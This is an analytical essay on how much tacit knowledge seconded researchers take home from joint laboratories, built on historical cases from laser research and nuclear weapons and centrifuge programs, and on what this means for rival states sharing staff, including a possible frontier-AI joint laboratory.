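# What seconded researchers carry home from joint laboratories, and whether it deters rival states from sharing staff

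## Secondees, tacit knowledge and the worry about rivals

When several states build something together, such as a reactor or a research laboratory, some of the staff are usually *secondees*, researchers or engineers whom a home employer or government lends to the project for a limited time. A secondee might spend two years in the shared laboratory and then return to a national program that competes with those of the other members. Even if they leave every document behind, they take home a sense of which approaches failed, practical skill with the equipment, and a list of former colleagues they can call. People disagree about how much this is worth to the *home program*, the national or company effort to which the secondee returns, and about whether the prospect of such transfers leads rival governments to keep their own staff at home or turn away staff from other states.

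*Spillover* is any capability that a home program gains beyond the outputs the members agreed to share. Some spillover bothers nobody, but it becomes a problem when the home program belongs to a competitor.

### Lending, hiring and spying

ITER, the fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States are building in France, has a fairly typical secondment scheme. An institute in a member country proposes one of its employees, who works at the project as an associate. The revised rules allow an assignment to be extended by up to two years (ITER, 2023). Only nationals of the participating countries can apply, and ITER gives associates only non-core, non-managerial work. The European Space Agency takes on experts from public administrations on similar terms. They must have worked for their home employer for at least twelve months beforehand, be eligible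 for security clearance, and remain employed there throughout the secondment (ESA, 2015).

That unbroken tie separates secondment from hiring someone away. A researcher who changes employers takes the skill across once, and the old employer loses it. A secondee's employer gives up the skill for a while and expects it back, improved. Secondment also differs from spying because the host consents to it, knowing the secondee's employer, nationality and rough date of departure. A spy's host does not know whom the spy works for. The host of a secondee can therefore set limits in advance, and has a weak case for complaint afterwards.

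States have long deliberately sought *know-how transfer*, which means passing on practical skill through training or joint work rather than handing over equipment or documents. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that successful nuclear programs almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. These programs sent their own people abroad early on, often with nuclear energy as the stated purpose, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. After 1991, the United States paid to keep unemployed Soviet weapons scientists from leaving for states seeking nuclear weapons. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

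Carrigan shows that the pattern is common but does not estimate how much the training was worth. The "almost never" also has exceptions. In *The Less Apparent Component*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis points to signs that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

*Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that people can write down and copy, such as drawings, code and reports. *Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgment that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, so people learn it by working alongside someone who has it. MacKenzie, writing with Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines*, defined the two in nearly these terms in a study of how nuclear weapons designers work. How quickly a returning secondee can pass on tacit knowledge depends partly on whether it could be written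 down. The secondee can email a detail that the manual lacks only because nobody thought to include it, but a feel for the apparatus takes longer to teach.

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who turned to philosophy. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist stays upright without being able to say how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains this by two kinds of awareness. People attend to a whole, such as the ride or the stroke of a bat, while relying on many particulars they do not attend to. If they switch their attention to the particulars, the performance fails. Much professional judgment works the same way. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and may still be unable to diagnose it until they have practised at the bedside with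 a teacher's guidance. Polanyi also gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

Polanyi also had a political purpose. According to Dennis, he feared state control of science and thought tacit knowledge was too personal for any state to possess. Secondment partly gets around this limit, because a government that cannot possess the skill itself can still lend out a researcher and take them back.

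### The TEA laser

The best-known evidence that papers alone are not enough to pass on a technique comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric"), after keeping it classified for two years. In the summer of 1971, for *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to (five university departments and two government establishments). Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or did not. Collins interviewed people at each laboratory, later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain, and mapped who had learned from whom.

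He compared knowledge passed on in journal articles, preprints and internal reports with knowledge passed on through visits, telephone calls and people moving between laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one whose laser already worked. Four of the twelve transfers on his map involved someone moving for a long stay, for example as a visiting fellow or on a student placement. Two attempts failed because the teacher "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

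Collins gave the plainest explanation decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram naturally puts it on the bench, which makes the wire to the top electrode too long. The wire's inductance, its tendency to oppose changes in current, is then too high for the device to lase. A builder who had visited a working laser had seen the complicated metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode, and built one too.

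The hosts often did not understand why they had succeeded. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the more advanced version worked. So a visitor could copy or miss something vital without either side noticing.

Scientists withheld some of this knowledge deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Laboratories welcomed visitors and answered their questions, but volunteered little. The British universities barely helped one another, and a scientist at a small laboratory said this was because a larger one might pick up its ideas and get ahead faster. The exception was a British defence laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon, which became the national source of advice. He attributes this to its being so far ahead that it had the least to fear.

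Collins studied one craft in a small set of laboratories, and he chose it because it suited his argument. The field was so new that hardly anyone had learned its skills in training. Eight of the twelve transfers needed only visits and calls, which weakens any claim that learning the craft takes two years inside a laboratory. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were also no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the advanced version, so able outsiders can sometimes reach the same result on their own.

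### What a returnee may carry

A secondee can bring home documents, knowledge of what works and what failed, hands-on skill, and contacts. A host can stop some of these from leaving much more easily than others.

Documents are the simplest case. They hold explicit knowledge, and people can copy them perfectly and pass them on without a secondee. Carrigan notes that Iraqi centrifuge scientists drew on the specifications in a 1960 report by the engineer Gernot Zippe. A host can classify documents or lock them away.

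Knowledge of what works and what failed can often be stated in a sentence, but it is seldom published. One laboratory in the laser study could not machine its electrodes to the fine tolerances it thought the design required, and Collins puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed the same shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In Iran, centrifuges kept destroying themselves, and engineers eventually found that assembly workers were handling the parts with bare hands. A trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Carrigan estimates that the engineers lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work before they learned this. Someone returning from a plant where everybody wore gloves could have told them immediately,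 and searching that person at the plant gate would not have kept the knowledge from leaving.

Tacit knowledge also includes simply knowing that something can be done. A physicist who had built helium-neon lasers told Collins that they took so much patience to start that a newcomer would never believe they could work, but people managed it once they knew it was possible.

Hands-on skill transfers more slowly. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group at Moscow State University had for about twenty years reported a high quality factor, or Q, for sapphire that Western laboratories could not match. Q expresses how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, and it mattered for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither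 visit produced the high value, but the visits convinced the Glasgow team that the Russian results were genuine, so the team kept trying through months of failure. The team finally measured the high value in June 1999, after another week with the same visitor.

Together, the visits changed almost everything about the Glasgow group's procedure. The group replaced steel piano wire with fine silk thread, shortened the suspension, and learned that exploratory runs needed only half the pumping time. They learned to grease the thread with lard, or by drawing it behind an ear, and to judge the amount by feel. Most of all, they learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days, where they would once have accepted a reading after a morning's work. Soon afterwards a member of the Glasgow team repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, using what the team had learned as a returning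 secondee might. An Australian group reported reaching the result independently that July, so the visits were not the only way to achieve it.

Contacts are the easiest to overlook of the things secondees carry home. Six of the twelve links in the laser study grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment, and one North American link began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. The only link that started with an unsolicited letter seemed fragile until students went to work at the source. Returning secondees have someone to call when a machine fails. But a host government can stop its researchers from answering, and a contact, unlike a skill, is then no longer useful.

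One person can bring back only so much. Skills decay without practice, as MacKenzie points out, so a secondee who comes home to no project will gradually lose them. Collins later argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to individuals, a thesis that Taber sets out in a review of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Something similar may hold for a large research team, in which case a lone returnee carries only part of what the team could do. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge does not stop weapons programs but makes them fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. The natural measure of what a secondee carries home is therefore the time it saves.

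### Black-boxing

The time saved shrinks as a technology matures and tacit skills are *black-boxed*, or built into machines and programs that people without those skills can use. One of Dennis's two examples is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. In its early days, a laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Laboratories now buy a PCR machine and train people to use it.

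The second is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence developed at Berkeley. His group published many papers about it, yet only people who had already built a cyclotron could build another elsewhere. When Merle Tuve, one of the leading experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure the project succeeded. Today a company can buy a sophisticated accelerator for industrial use. The TEA laser also became a commercial product, within a few years. Two Canadian firms acquired rights to make it, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

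A skill that a host guards closely in the first year of a project may be on sale by the tenth. But buying it is not always enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from Iraq's nuclear program that off-the-shelf technology still requires tacit knowledge.

### Why a state may refuse a good bargain

*Relative gains* are what a state gains compared with a rival, rather than in absolute terms. Suppose a joint laboratory would bring one member's home program forward by two years and a rival's by four. Both would benefit, but the first state may still refuse because it would lose two years relative to its rival, which might use the advantage to threaten it or take its markets. This difference would hardly matter between friendly states.

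Secondees make this calculation harder because members can divide patents or machine time by treaty but cannot know beforehand whose people will learn more. A program that lags has more to learn but may be less able to use the lessons. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. His study of laser builders also suggests that a laboratory far ahead of the others loses little by being generous, but this may not be true of governments. Grimbledon risked some prestige by helping universities, whereas a state that leads in a military technology could weaken its own security by sharing it.

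Instead of refusing one another's staff, the members can admit them and restrict what they see. *Compartmentalisation* limits each person to the part of a project that their own task requires. This reduces what secondees can take home, but also what they can contribute. It works less well where the hosts do not know which details matter, as was often the case with the laser builders.

No group of rival states yet runs a joint laboratory for *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of building them. The evidence has to come from comparable cases in nuclear research, industry and aerospace, and from AI researchers who have moved between employers or countries. The comparison is loose in at least one respect, because a finished AI model is a file that a thief can copy whole, unlike a plutonium plant. The older cases are a closer match for the skill of building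 the next model. In each case, it matters who went, what they worked on, what they took home, what the home effort still had to do for itself, and how the partners then changed their rules on staff.

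## Working from documents alone: Livermore and the Soviet bomb project

Programs that had documents but no experienced staff can help show what experienced people add. Nuclear weapons offer several examples, because detailed descriptions of working bombs reached teams that had never built one. If such a team needs nearly as long as the original builders did, a secondee who can supply what the documents leave out is very valuable. But if the team succeeds quickly, the host should worry more about leaked documents than about visiting researchers.

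In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known case that a bomb project needs experienced people as well as documents. They argued that bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". If two generations passed without anyone designing or making them, a state that wanted them back would have to reinvent them, even with all the old files. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers, and the record of how the bomb spread to other countries. The idea still has followers, including Ritchie (2023), whose *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

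### Los Alamos and its designers

Much of the physics was already known when the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, and the physicists expected the rest to be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, had written that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan was for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because the task would be too simple. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but many of the new staff did practical engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

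That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because the knowledge the physicists lacked in 1943 might have been written down in other fields, such as metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that historians had not examined the records with this question in mind, so the argument depends heavily on the interviews.

They spoke to nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. The designers said that written knowledge had not replaced personal skill, even though by the late 1980s they were working with computer programs of up to a million lines. The programs were approximations, and a prediction within 25 percent of the measured explosive yield counted as pretty good. Designers compensated with what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which changes to a weapon would matter. One of them had tried to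 put all of this into a classified textbook and had given up.

A new designer, even one with a background in the right physics, took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. On these figures, a researcher seconded to a weapons laboratory for two years would go home well before becoming useful. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another counted about seventy.

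The judgment belonged to groups as well as individuals. Senior designers reviewed the work of junior ones, and factories that found nicked or scratched components asked the laboratories whether the damage mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

A pause in American testing that began in 1958 suggests what happens when this experience declines. Over about three years, some senior staff left, and those who remained relied more on the computer programs. One veteran recalled that younger colleagues really believed the calculations once the senior staff had gone. When testing resumed, the laboratories found that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of their weapons.

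The designers had a motive for telling these stories, because a comprehensive test ban was under discussion in the early 1990s and the claim that computers cannot replace judgment is an argument for continuing to test. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists had reason to promote their programs, but they did not claim that the programs were enough either. These points are a fairly good answer to the suspicion that the designers were arguing from self-interest.

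It does not account for the kind of weapon these people knew. All but the oldest had spent their careers on sophisticated designs with little margin for error, and a cruder bomb is more forgiving. The five- and ten-year figures therefore apply to refining a mature arsenal, not to building a first bomb, which wartime Los Alamos did in under three years with nobody who had designed one before.

### Livermore, 1952 to 1955

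In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Cleared staff there could read everything Los Alamos had written down, including its diagrams and test data, but hardly any of them had designed a weapon. About forty people from the University of California at Berkeley formed the core of the laboratory, and some twenty of them were physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Teller, who had campaigned for the laboratory, had concentrated on the hydrogen bomb during the war and had little experience of designing simpler fission bombs.

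Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, were humiliating. The first explosion was so weak that it left the device's tower standing, and Livermore staff tried but failed to pull the tower down with a jeep before photographers from Los Alamos arrived. A hydrogen bomb test in April 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after opening, and others did not begin to trust it as a design laboratory until 1956.

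Dennis treats the episode as an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon from someone else's explicit knowledge, but Livermore was not trying to build what the papers described. Its leaders had decided against copying Los Alamos, and its first two devices used a novel material in the hope of making bombs smaller. Los Alamos might have failed with the same idea. An experienced designer on site could perhaps have warned Livermore against it, though this is a guess. The two laboratories were also on poor terms. Los Alamos staff resented Teller's criticism and felt that they had been denied credit for the first thermonuclear explosion. They handed over the files correctly and gave some technical help, but working face to face was not always easy. A secondee in an unfriendly host laboratory would probably have similar difficulties.

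### The Soviet copy

The Soviet Union tried to copy a Los Alamos design, which Livermore would not do. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, had worked on central parts of the plutonium bomb and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it. No Soviet scientist took part in the American project, and nobody from that project joined the Soviet one, so this is about the closest known case to a transfer through documents alone.

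In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb team, and a few trusted colleagues received the documents. They were already working on a design of their own but thought it safer to copy one that had exploded. Although Stalin gave the work very high priority, it took four years, slightly longer than the original bomb had taken.

Khariton asked for seventy people to staff the new weapons centre, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because Soviet scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Some of that work may have been done out of caution, since a team working from stolen papers has to check that the papers are right. The engineering gave the most trouble. The scientists knew little about mass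 production, and in 1948 General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, became Khariton's deputy to take charge of it. The Soviet Union therefore already had some of the missing skill, in people who had no connection to Los Alamos.

The papers, together with the official history of the American project that the US government published in 1945, gave the Soviet team the confidence to drop several lines of work that the Americans had pursued in parallel. Carrigan rates this help higher than Khariton did, and describes the spread of explicit knowledge since the war as extraordinarily helpful to a number of national programs.

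Britain set out to copy the same bomb with several Los Alamos veterans on its team, and took five years. The comparison is rough because Britain's team had less money and political backing than Khariton, but it does not support the idea that returning staff help a country copy a bomb quickly.

### What the delays measure

The American bomb program took roughly three years. Every later program for which MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish dates took longer: four years in the Soviet Union, about five each in Britain and France, and about nine in China. If people could easily learn the necessary knowledge from documents, the later programs should have been quicker.

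But they also had to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more money and people than the design work. A Soviet program that understood the bomb perfectly would still have had to build an atomic industry first. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken, and they decline to estimate it.

Livermore is the exception, because it could draw on the American stock of material. Its figure of thirty months is therefore the one least distorted by the time needed to obtain material, though the choice of novel designs distorts it in another way.

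Pakistan may be a better case. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a successfully tested bomb, and the Pakistanis still took several years to master it. Dennis, citing press reports, adds that a Chinese gift in 1982 included enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, and judges that it had minimal effect on how fast Pakistan progressed. If that is right, Pakistan had a proven design and enough material for a first weapon but still had to learn how to build it. The evidence comes from newspaper stories and unnamed officials, so it doesn't justify much confidence.

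Outside the United States, however, every country's first test seems to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as evidence against a strong version of their view. If bomb-making were a purely local craft, newcomers should have failed more often. Perhaps they succeeded because each first bomb used up years of scarce material and nobody would risk it on a half-understood device, whereas Livermore could tolerate failures. If so, inexperience made the newcomers' preparation longer.

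Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb made the step faster than it had, France being the exception, which is also awkward for the argument that tacit knowledge matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge counts for more in the first step than in later ones. If they are right, a returning secondee would help most where the home program has yet to build anything that works, and a rival already close behind the leader would have less to gain.

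### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore tested part of the question directly by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from open publications. American analysts were worried about the "Nth country", whichever state might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government has declassified about the project.

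David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both with recent doctorates, began that spring. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team could use the laboratory's unclassified library and its computers but had to avoid classified information. The managers expected the work to take a year. It took about three years part-time, or some three person-years of labour. In April 1967 the team was ready to stage a hypothetical test of its design. It had chosen the more difficult of the two wartime types of bomb, partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

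Dobson and Selden then briefed officials around the country and learned only after their last briefing at Livermore that the bomb would have worked. James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

The Livermore experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that newcomers cannot design a bomb without an experienced designer to teach them. A handful of beginners with a library did in three years of work what designers said required judgment built up over five or ten. They had some advantages over a team in an ordinary country. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates and the laboratory had picked them for independent research. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and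 the report lists possible security leaks that they noticed there. Like everyone after 1945, they knew that a bomb was possible.

Despite the result, Frank still thought people were needed. He told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. The laboratory took informal leaks seriously enough that it let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. The managers feared that the physicists might learn from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. Experienced colleagues constantly give away this kind of information without meaning to.

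Nobody built the bomb, though the design reportedly had enough detail for a machine shop to work from. The Soviet and British teams already had a design, and most of their difficulties came in manufacturing from it. A supporting study for the experiment assumed several hundred employees and a plant costing about $60 million, mainly to produce the plutonium. The experiment weakens the case that tacit knowledge matters in drawing up a first design, but barely affects the case that it matters in manufacture.

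### Gas centrifuges

The main example of a skill that turned out to matter much less is building gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for power stations or weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly every state could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the US State Department, drew on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on studies that the American and British governments had once kept secret. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, the research also included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

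His chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* reports that groups of ten to twenty engineers have built prototype centrifuges in one to two years, and that fourteen of the twenty countries that acquired centrifuges brought them, without foreign assistance, to a standard suitable for making weapons. These teams were tiny compared with the thousands of people who worked on early bombs, though a prototype is also far less than a plant.

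Gas centrifuge technology first spread through returning staff. Captured German and Austrian scientists and their Soviet colleagues had developed the basic modern machine in the Soviet Union by 1953. The prisoners still remembered the design principles when the Soviet authorities sent them home in 1956. Within a year, American intelligence had interviewed one of them, West Germany had hired two, and Dutch designers had learned the main ideas from another in a long talk at a conference. In 1958 the United States commissioned one of the former prisoners, Gernot Zippe, to rebuild the Soviet machine, and by 1960 it had released his reports to the public.

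After that, people mattered less. Nine more countries started programs, from Israel and France around 1960 to Brazil in 1979. The United States had been trying to limit the spread of the technology since at least 1954, when it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2015). It later persuaded Western research programs to classify their work, but by then the basic information was in libraries. Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools became good enough to make centrifuges.

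This only partly contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi, who studied bombs, whereas a centrifuge only makes the fuel. Their best evidence also comes from the 1940s and 1950s, before the tools improved. But producing fuel took up much of the time in every early program, so if that part has become easy, a returnee who knows how to do it saves less time. By Carrigan's estimate, the Iranian engineers who did not know to wear gloves lost weeks, which fits Kemp's picture fairly well. However, Kemp's survey includes countries such as Sweden, Italy and Japan, whose engineers could draw on plenty of skill from neighbouring industries, so it supports his conclusion better for states like these than for "nearly all".

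The two accounts differ more sharply on Iraq. Its weapons program began in the mid-1970s with ample money and bought specialised equipment from Western companies, but still had no bomb in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to a shortage of skilled people, though they also acknowledge the effect of the Israeli air raid that wrecked a key reactor in 1981. Kemp thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because the state could not run a research program. A returning secondee could ease a shortage of skill, but could probably do little about poor management.

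Even Kemp accepts that experienced people can make a difference. He found that outside help gave only two countries, South Africa and Iraq, a usable centrifuge capability sooner, and in both the help came from highly experienced German engineers. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that he also still considers export controls useful for slowing the spread of better-performing machines.

### A. Q. Khan and URENCO

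The most notorious transfer of centrifuge technology came out of URENCO, a joint uranium enrichment venture that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up under the Treaty of Almelo. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had finished a doctorate in Belgium, took a job in May 1972 at FDO, a Dutch laboratory and subcontractor to URENCO's Dutch partner. He was an employee there, not a secondee.

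Khan's job included work on documents classified up to secret. Within a week of starting, he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) records that he went back many times with his employers' consent, although he had no official clearance for the site. Under the treaty, all three governments would have had to agree before a foreigner saw such information, according to Nonpro Archive's *Part 1* (2021). This strict rule failed at a contractor two steps removed from the partners.

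Accounts differ on when the Dutch grew suspicious. According to the Carnegie chronology, their intelligence service was watching Khan soon after he arrived, because he asked technical questions unrelated to his own work. Nonpro Archive finds no grounds for suspicion before 1975. Time's *PAKISTAN* reports that someone caught him reading secret documents he had not been assigned to translate, and that his employers then moved him to a department with no connection to Almelo. He left for Pakistan in late 1975.

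Khan took design information and details of suppliers, and Pakistan later built its first bomb with centrifuge-enriched uranium, but Kemp thinks he probably slowed the program down. Pakistan already had a centrifuge effort under way, and Khan brought drawings of an advanced machine that was hard to make, without some of the necessary specifications. The engineers had to make compromises that left it performing worse than the simpler machines other countries usually developed themselves. Kemp says much the same about the countries to which Khan later sold the technology. The list of suppliers may have been more useful than the drawings, since Pakistani officials later bought components around Europe through agents and dummy companies.

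Khan's actions damaged trust among the partners regardless of how useful the drawings were. Hansard (1979) records that in June 1979, more than three years after Khan had left, British members of parliament asked whether security at Almelo protected the United Kingdom's interests and whether URENCO's intergovernmental committee would review what he had done. They also asked what control URENCO had over research that it passed to outside laboratories.

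## The British scientists at Los Alamos and the British bomb

The British government openly lent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, so they were true secondees. They helped build the first atomic bombs but had to leave the written records behind when they went home, whereas the Soviet bomb team had a description of the American bomb but nobody who had worked on it. Between 1947 and 1952 one of the secondees, William Penney, led a British team that built a bomb with almost no American help, so the case shows fairly directly how much returning staff can rebuild from memory.

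### The British Mission

By late 1943 the American project had far outgrown the British one. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) puts the American project's estimated total cost at more than a billion dollars, when Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British scientists in America, concluded that Britain should give up its own wartime project and send people to help with the American one. The United States had agreed to take them in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, after a long dispute.

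Fakley, a British defence official, lists nineteen members of the mission at Los Alamos. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick gives the number as two dozen in *Foreword* (2021), an introduction to a set of papers on the first atomic test. The counts may differ because some include visitors such as Niels Bohr. By either count, the mission was a tiny part of the laboratory's technical staff.

The laboratory spread the British scientists among its existing groups, and six came to lead groups themselves. Otto Frisch ran the experiments on critical assemblies, which showed how much uranium a bomb needed. Egon Bretscher led early experiments towards a hydrogen bomb, and George Placzek led a group on composite weapons, according to Piccolo (2023) in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*. Rudolf Peierls headed a group in the Theoretical Division that worked on implosion, the method the plutonium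 bomb relied on. Penney and P. B. Moon also led groups. Ernest Titterton, an expert in fast electronics, was responsible for the timing system of the first test in July 1945 and triggered the explosion, according to Newton in *Ernest William Titterton 1916-1990*. Anthony French describes working for Bretscher in Enrico Fermi's division in *Recollections of a very junior physicist at Los Alamos, 1944-1946*.

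The mission taught Los Alamos a good deal about hydrodynamics, the physics of how fluids move. Implosion is a problem in hydrodynamics, but the laboratory's theorists were mostly nuclear physicists. *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (T. A. Chadwick and M. B. Chadwick, 2021) describes a letter of February 1944 in which Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, asked for Peierls because Los Alamos needed British knowledge of blast waves. Oppenheimer's successor, Norris Bradbury, later wrote that the mission had supplied most of the laboratory's experience in theoretical hydrodynamics. Some of this knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the Americans' work on implosion had been too formal and mathematical, and that most of the simple physical intuition came from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist who visited as a consultant.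 The explosives in the first test also originated in British defence research.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, often acknowledged the British contribution but added that the United States could have managed without it. Fakley thinks nobody can measure the contribution objectively, and suggests that the visitors' most unusual service was to give second opinions in a closed community that had no other source of them.

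The laboratory placed no British scientist in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. It is unclear whether the Americans meant to keep them out or had no need of them. Mark Chadwick notes that plutonium was the one major area of the wartime work that owed nothing to earlier British research, though the laboratory's leading metallurgist, Cyril Smith, had emigrated from England. Smith had become an American citizen, so he was not on loan and had no British employer to return to.

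### A cut-off after the fact

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act. The original bill offered some international exchange of scientific information. While Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and a British physicist who had worked at the joint laboratory in Montreal went to prison. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, records that a section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The final law allowed the death penalty for communicating "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information.

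British scientists lost access even to reports they had written. The Americans still asked Penney and Titterton to help with the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and afterwards made Titterton head of the Electronics Division at Los Alamos. Bradbury tried hard to keep Titterton, who was the last member of the mission to leave, on 12 April 1947.

The Act could stop documents and future conversations, but it could not stop the secondees from using what they had already learned. In Britain, former members of the mission helped write from memory what they called a "working manual" of the American bomb, which they hoped would let Britain duplicate the weapon "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Klaus Fuchs was especially useful, partly because he had been memorising and removing material for the Soviet Union.

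Two British documents from the period suggest what the returnees could write down. Penney completed a general description of the bomb on 1 July 1947, within weeks of starting to assemble his team. It broke the job into tasks and listed the questions that needed more research. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Britain's First Plans for Developing an Atomic Bomb*, it was about as detailed as the one Fuchs gave the Soviets. James Tuck, who had worked much more closely than Penney on the device itself, wrote fuller notes that his colleagues called "Tuck's Bible". Britain has never released them.

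The British scientists did bring home a little written material. French took his own notes of a course on neutron physics that Fermi gave at Los Alamos, and *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008) describes how he turned them into a final version in England in 1947. Some contacts also survived for work unrelated to weapons. When Titterton needed neutrons for his experiments in Britain, he posted photographic plates to laboratories in the United States, and friends from Los Alamos exposed them for him.

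If the Act was meant to keep the bomb an American monopoly, it failed with Britain and may have given the British another reason to build one. Brown argues that they built it partly because they distrusted the United States, and also because they feared the Soviet Union and wanted to remain a great power. But they had started contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, almost a year before the Act became law, so they would quite possibly have built a bomb anyway.

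### Few of the returnees built the bomb

Britain could not assume that its scientists would come back to government work. At the end of 1945 a two-man recruiting board went to North America to interview them. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a set of extracts from the official history (Gowing, 1974), reports that the scientists in Montreal turned on the board because they had come to distrust government service. They were reluctant to join even Harwell, the new atomic research establishment, until they learned that John Cockcroft, their director in Canada, would run it. Gowing thinks that only Cockcroft or James Chadwick could have attracted them, and that Harwell could not have succeeded without them.

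Penney had also gone back to a university at first. He took charge of the government's armament research in January 1946, but ministers did not decide to make a bomb until January 1947, and nobody asked him to lead the work until that May. *First Waltz*, a history of Britain's first atomic bomb, credits him with both the formal knowledge and the tacit know-how to pass the essentials on to a new team. Most of the others had gone elsewhere. Fuchs, Bretscher and Titterton were working on atomic energy at Harwell, where the bomb project could consult them. Titterton advised it part-time while publishing prolifically on nuclear physics, then left for a chair in Australia in April 1951, a year and a half before the first British test.

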